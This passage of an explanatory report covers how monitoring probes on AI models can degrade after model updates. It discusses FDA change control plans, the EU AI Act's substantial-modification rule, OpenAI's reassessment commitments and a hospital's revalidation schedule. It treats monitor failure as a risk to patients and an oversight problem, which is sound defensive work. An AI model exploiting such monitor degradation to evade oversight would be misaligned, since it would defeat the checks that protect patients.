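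The researchers should also check whether each alarm came before the clinicians had noticed the problem. A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would respond to the alarms or start ignoring them after too many false ones. That requires a further study in which clinicians see the alarms.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering silent trials as evidence for devices built on generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's August discussion paper sets no requirements but describes evidence ranging from tests on past patient data, through shadow deployment, to studies that follow new patients.

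### The FDA's change control plans

Under US rules, a manufacturer may need a new application when it significantly changes a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets it get certain changes to AI software authorised in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Vecchione listed these parts in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* when the previous version of the guidance appeared in December 2024.

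Suppose a manufacturer has authorisation for a sepsis alarm for adults. Under its plan, the manufacturer will retrain the model once a year on new data of the same kind. Each new version must catch at least 80% of cases on a protected test set and raise false alarms for at most 10% of patients without sepsis. It must also perform no worse than before for any age group.

- **Inside the plan:** The retrained model catches 83% with 8% false alarms, and every age group does at least as well as before. The manufacturer may release it without a new application.
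- **Outside the plan:** The manufacturer wants to use the alarm for children, or let it order antibiotics by itself. Either would change what the device is for, and the planned tests don't cover it.

A retrained model that caught only 78% would also be outside the plan, even though the manufacturer had planned the retraining. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has published guidance intended to harmonise the rules.

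A plan works well when the manufacturer controls the change. Many generative AI devices use another company's model, and a manufacturer can't describe an update in advance if it doesn't know what the supplier will change. The discussion paper raises this problem, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before an update would give manufacturers time to revalidate.

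The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients could get useful devices sooner, but the approval would depend on monitors that can stop working after an update, so the manufacturer would have to revalidate the monitors too.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

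The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company can reset a monitor's threshold without a new assessment if the new threshold is within limits that the original assessment covered. Replacing the host model could be a substantial modification if the company had not planned for it and the tool became less accurate. Using the tool to decide whom to dismiss would change its purpose. If an employer using the tool makes a substantial modification, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

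The Act also requires post-market monitoring. The provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must use that data to check that the system still complies. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties follow the same delayed timetable as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

### What OpenAI promises to reassess

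Developers of the most capable models face separate rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reason to believe that the grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident.

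OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. Releasing an updated model may trigger lighter tests.

These promises go further than scheduled reviews because an event can trigger a reassessment. But they concern the risks of the model as a whole, and OpenAI sets no maximum error rate for a monitor and no deadline for retesting one. The Mistral upgrade shows why that matters, since a probe's detection rate could fall by half while the model's capabilities stayed much the same.

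### How often to revalidate

The hospital can weigh the computing needed to revalidate the probe against what could happen if it skips the check. If the probe's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, nurses would have to read about 280 more messages a day, which would take 14 hours at three minutes each. If detection fell from 74% to 37%, the probe would miss nearly four more emergencies a day, or about 50 in two weeks. Revalidating it on 1,000 stored messages takes about as much computing as scoring half a day's traffic.

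The full procedure takes much more work. It lasts weeks, and clinicians have to label messages. If the supplier releases a new version every month and revalidation takes six weeks, the hospital will never catch up. Waiting can also harm patients, for example if the new version corrects errors about drug doses.

The hospital should therefore rerun the regression set after every update, however small. Shire and Kim found the largest threshold errors after their shortest fine-tuning runs, so the amount of training is a poor guide to the risk. They also tested how well counting false positives on stored harmless prompts detects a false positive rate that has at least doubled or halved. Across 156 tests, the count detected 94% of such changes but gave a false warning in 11% of the other cases. Because the count can miss changes, the hospital should keep a short shadow run even when the count looks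 normal. A clear change in either error rate, a new site or a new use would call for the full procedure.

If a correction can't wait, the hospital could release the update with a temporarily lower threshold. Flagging 5% of harmless messages would take nurses about five hours a day instead of one. The hospital might manage that for a few weeks while it measures how many emergencies the probe still misses.

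A company with dozens of probes may not be able to test them all at once. Duan trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. When there was time to check only 30% of the combinations, using the program's ranking to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. Duan recommends the program only for deciding which probes to test first, because a probe with a low predicted risk can still fail.
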